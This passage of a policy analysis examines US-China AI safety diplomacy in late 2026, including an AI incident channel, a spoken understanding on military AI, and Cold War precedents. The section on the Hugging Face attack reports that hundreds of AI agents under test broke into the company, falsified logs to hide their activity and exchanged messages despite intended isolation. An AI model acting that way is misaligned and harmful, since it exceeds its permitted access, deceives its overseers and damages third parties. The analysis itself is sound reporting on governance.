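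Planning for the next meeting was slow, or at least not very public. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

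AI came up when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they released no joint text about it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

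Bessent described such an agreement on American television the next day, but his words, in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, leave its scope uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If an officer ordered a large drone attack and the drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but seem to break the first. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to settle the question. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

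On 20 November, Trump also promised reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He had rejected global regulation of AI on the same trip.

It is unclear whether the separate dialogue promised for November took place. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, lists several recent military meetings between the two countries but no AI dialogue. That article is mainly about defence, so the omission doesn't prove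 the meeting fell through. The known results for November are therefore Xi's general call for coordination, Bessent's account of a spoken understanding, and Trump's promise of guardrails.

Putting trade officials in charge gives the dialogue regular meetings and direct access to both presidents, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The 1972 naval agreement worked differently because the officers who ran it did not negotiate tariffs and had a strong interest in not losing ships.

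### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and an accident in July 2026 shows the kind of incident it would have to handle. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

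Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

If the agents had instead attacked ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China, Chinese officials would have known by 16 July that hundreds of coordinated programs had broken into a leading Chinese technology company and tried to hide the evidence. That would have looked very much like an attack by the American government. If Beijing had used the incident channel to ask, Washington could honestly have said only that it didn't know. A quick denial would have been worse, because four days later an American company would have turned out to be responsible.

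Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it's unclear how either government could assure the other that such an attack wasn't deliberate. A channel might have helped a little even before 20 July. A Chinese enquiry could have led American officials to ask every large developer to check its running tests, and OpenAI might then have found its agents sooner. But the two governments would first have to settle several questions that their public statements leave open.

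| What the channel needs | What the governments have said publicly | What would have happened in the imagined ModelScope attack |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for sending a warning | It is for "AI incidents", with no definition | Officials might have disagreed about whether the attack counted |
| Staff at each end | Nothing about who they would be | Diplomats would have needed engineers able to interpret falsified logs |
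| A duty on companies to tell their own government | No shared rule | Washington might have heard from OpenAI late or not at all |
| An agreed response | Nothing about what follows a warning | Beijing wouldn't have known whether to expect evidence, help or only an explanation |

Setting the threshold partly means choosing how much harm has to occur. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The ModelScope attack would clearly qualify. Chan, the China specialist at Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, an attack on a site that hosts models might not qualify, even though it could easily start a dispute.

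A high threshold also gives staff little practice. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents from one country enter computers in the other without permission 200 times a year and endanger lives once. Triolo's trigger would produce about four warnings a week. A rule limited to danger to life would produce one a year, and the staff handling it might never have used the system. But a rival would learn a lot from four detailed reports a week about a country's AI agents and the weaknesses in its networks.

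Domestic reporting may be the most serious gap. Triolo says both governments would first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Existing rules don't fit together well. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. California gives AI developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state government. In the ModelScope case, Washington was supposed to warn Beijing, but Beijing would probably have heard from the victim well before Washington heard from the company responsible.

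A government that had deliberately used AI agents to attack its rival could claim through the incident channel that the attack was an accident. To be believed after a real accident, American officials might therefore have to hand over records of the agents' actions and instructions, the details they would most want to withhold. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but says its survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says word should quickly reach the leaders of both countries if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Staff would have to recognise such an incident within minutes, before anyone knew its cause.

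EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. In July, OpenAI took a week after an attack ended to identify its own agents. Until developers can do this faster, a prompt warning may be impossible even with a good communication line.

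### What survived the chip dispute

Contact between the two governments held up well in the autumn of 2026, even as relations over technology worsened. Trump and Xi approved the AI dialogue less than three weeks after American agencies made their distillation accusations. They met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

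The two militaries also held a two-day meeting on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November, and their naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times.

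The AI arrangements may still be fragile, since Beijing also kept talking because it wanted to stop further chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials see Trump as their best option for containing the dispute because they blame divisions within his administration for the new curbs. If she is right, the safety talks survived because both presidents wanted something else from each other. The talks could end when that changes, and the two countries' trade truce is due to expire in January 2027.

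The AI arrangements have not yet been tested by a crisis that either government saw as an affront, such as Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan or the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. The chip dispute is serious, but officials on both sides expected it and could plan around it.

Most of the arrangements made since 2023 still exist, but the parties promised so little that it is often impossible to tell whether they have complied.

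| Arrangement | On paper in late 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No known withdrawals | No specific duty to keep or break |
| Lima statement on nuclear decisions | No known withdrawal | No public means of checking |
| Seoul company commitments | Still in place | No Chinese signatory published a framework by the deadline |
| Network of AI institutes | Active under a new name | Members run and publish joint tests, without China |
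| International AI Safety Report | Two full editions | Published as planned, the second without American backing |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | No known warning sent |
| Understanding on military AI | Only Bessent's spoken account | No text or monitoring |

Partners did more of the work that outsiders can confirm, such as the joint tests, while rivals mostly issued statements. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, in which rivals avoid any check that reveals too much. The difference could also reflect how new the AI arrangements are. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was reached about four years after Washington first proposed talks in 1968, while the incident channel was barely two months old at the end of November.

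### Whether more is possible

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit may already have produced nearly as much as the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement on AI harder. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

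Stafford and Trager's bargaining model gives this view some support, because its laggard will not give up the race if it is close enough to win. But the model is about giving up research. An incident line would not require either country to slow down, so the size of the gap should matter much less. Chan even thinks the American lead helps, because Trump's confidence in it makes him more willing to approve talks. But he agrees with McGuire about how far cooperation can go, and considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

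Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the case for regular contact in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The Cold War record supports them. American and Soviet naval officers used the same procedure every year, even when nothing serious had happened, so they knew each other when something did. The two governments also set up a hotline in 1963, and its operators sent each other test messages every hour. When war broke out in the Middle East in 1967, the line was working, and American and Soviet leaders used it many times. Washington and Beijing could test an AI incident line in the same way, with invented accidents that reveal nothing about real models.

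Governments can also break off long-established talks. China and the United States had been holding naval meetings for over two decades when Beijing cancelled them in 2022. Chinese leaders have often cut military contact to show displeasure, and junior officials' experience of talking to each other doesn't help if their superiors order them not to answer. An AI channel would be more dependable if both governments promised in advance to keep it open during disputes over Taiwan or trade, but neither has publicly made that promise.

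Chinese objections are strongest when a proposal would limit the pace of development. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published new calls for caution on 30 November. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several prominent Chinese experts opposed slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong soon afterwards. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. From Beijing's point of view, a general slowdown could keep American companies ahead and leave chip controls in force.

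This objection is partly about who benefits, and a country that is behind will often have a reason to call a speed limit unfair. But the Hong Kong speakers did not dismiss the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI systems had already begun helping to build their successors. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Triolo, from the American side, had said the incident channel's first need was compulsory reporting.

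Aviation also shows what such a system can achieve between the United States and China. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators took part in the Chinese inquiry, as international rules allow for the country that built the aircraft. Relations were bad at the time, but the Americans helped recover data from the flight recorders. Three years later, China had still not published a final report, and its aviation authority had refused a request for information, saying that disclosure might endanger national security.
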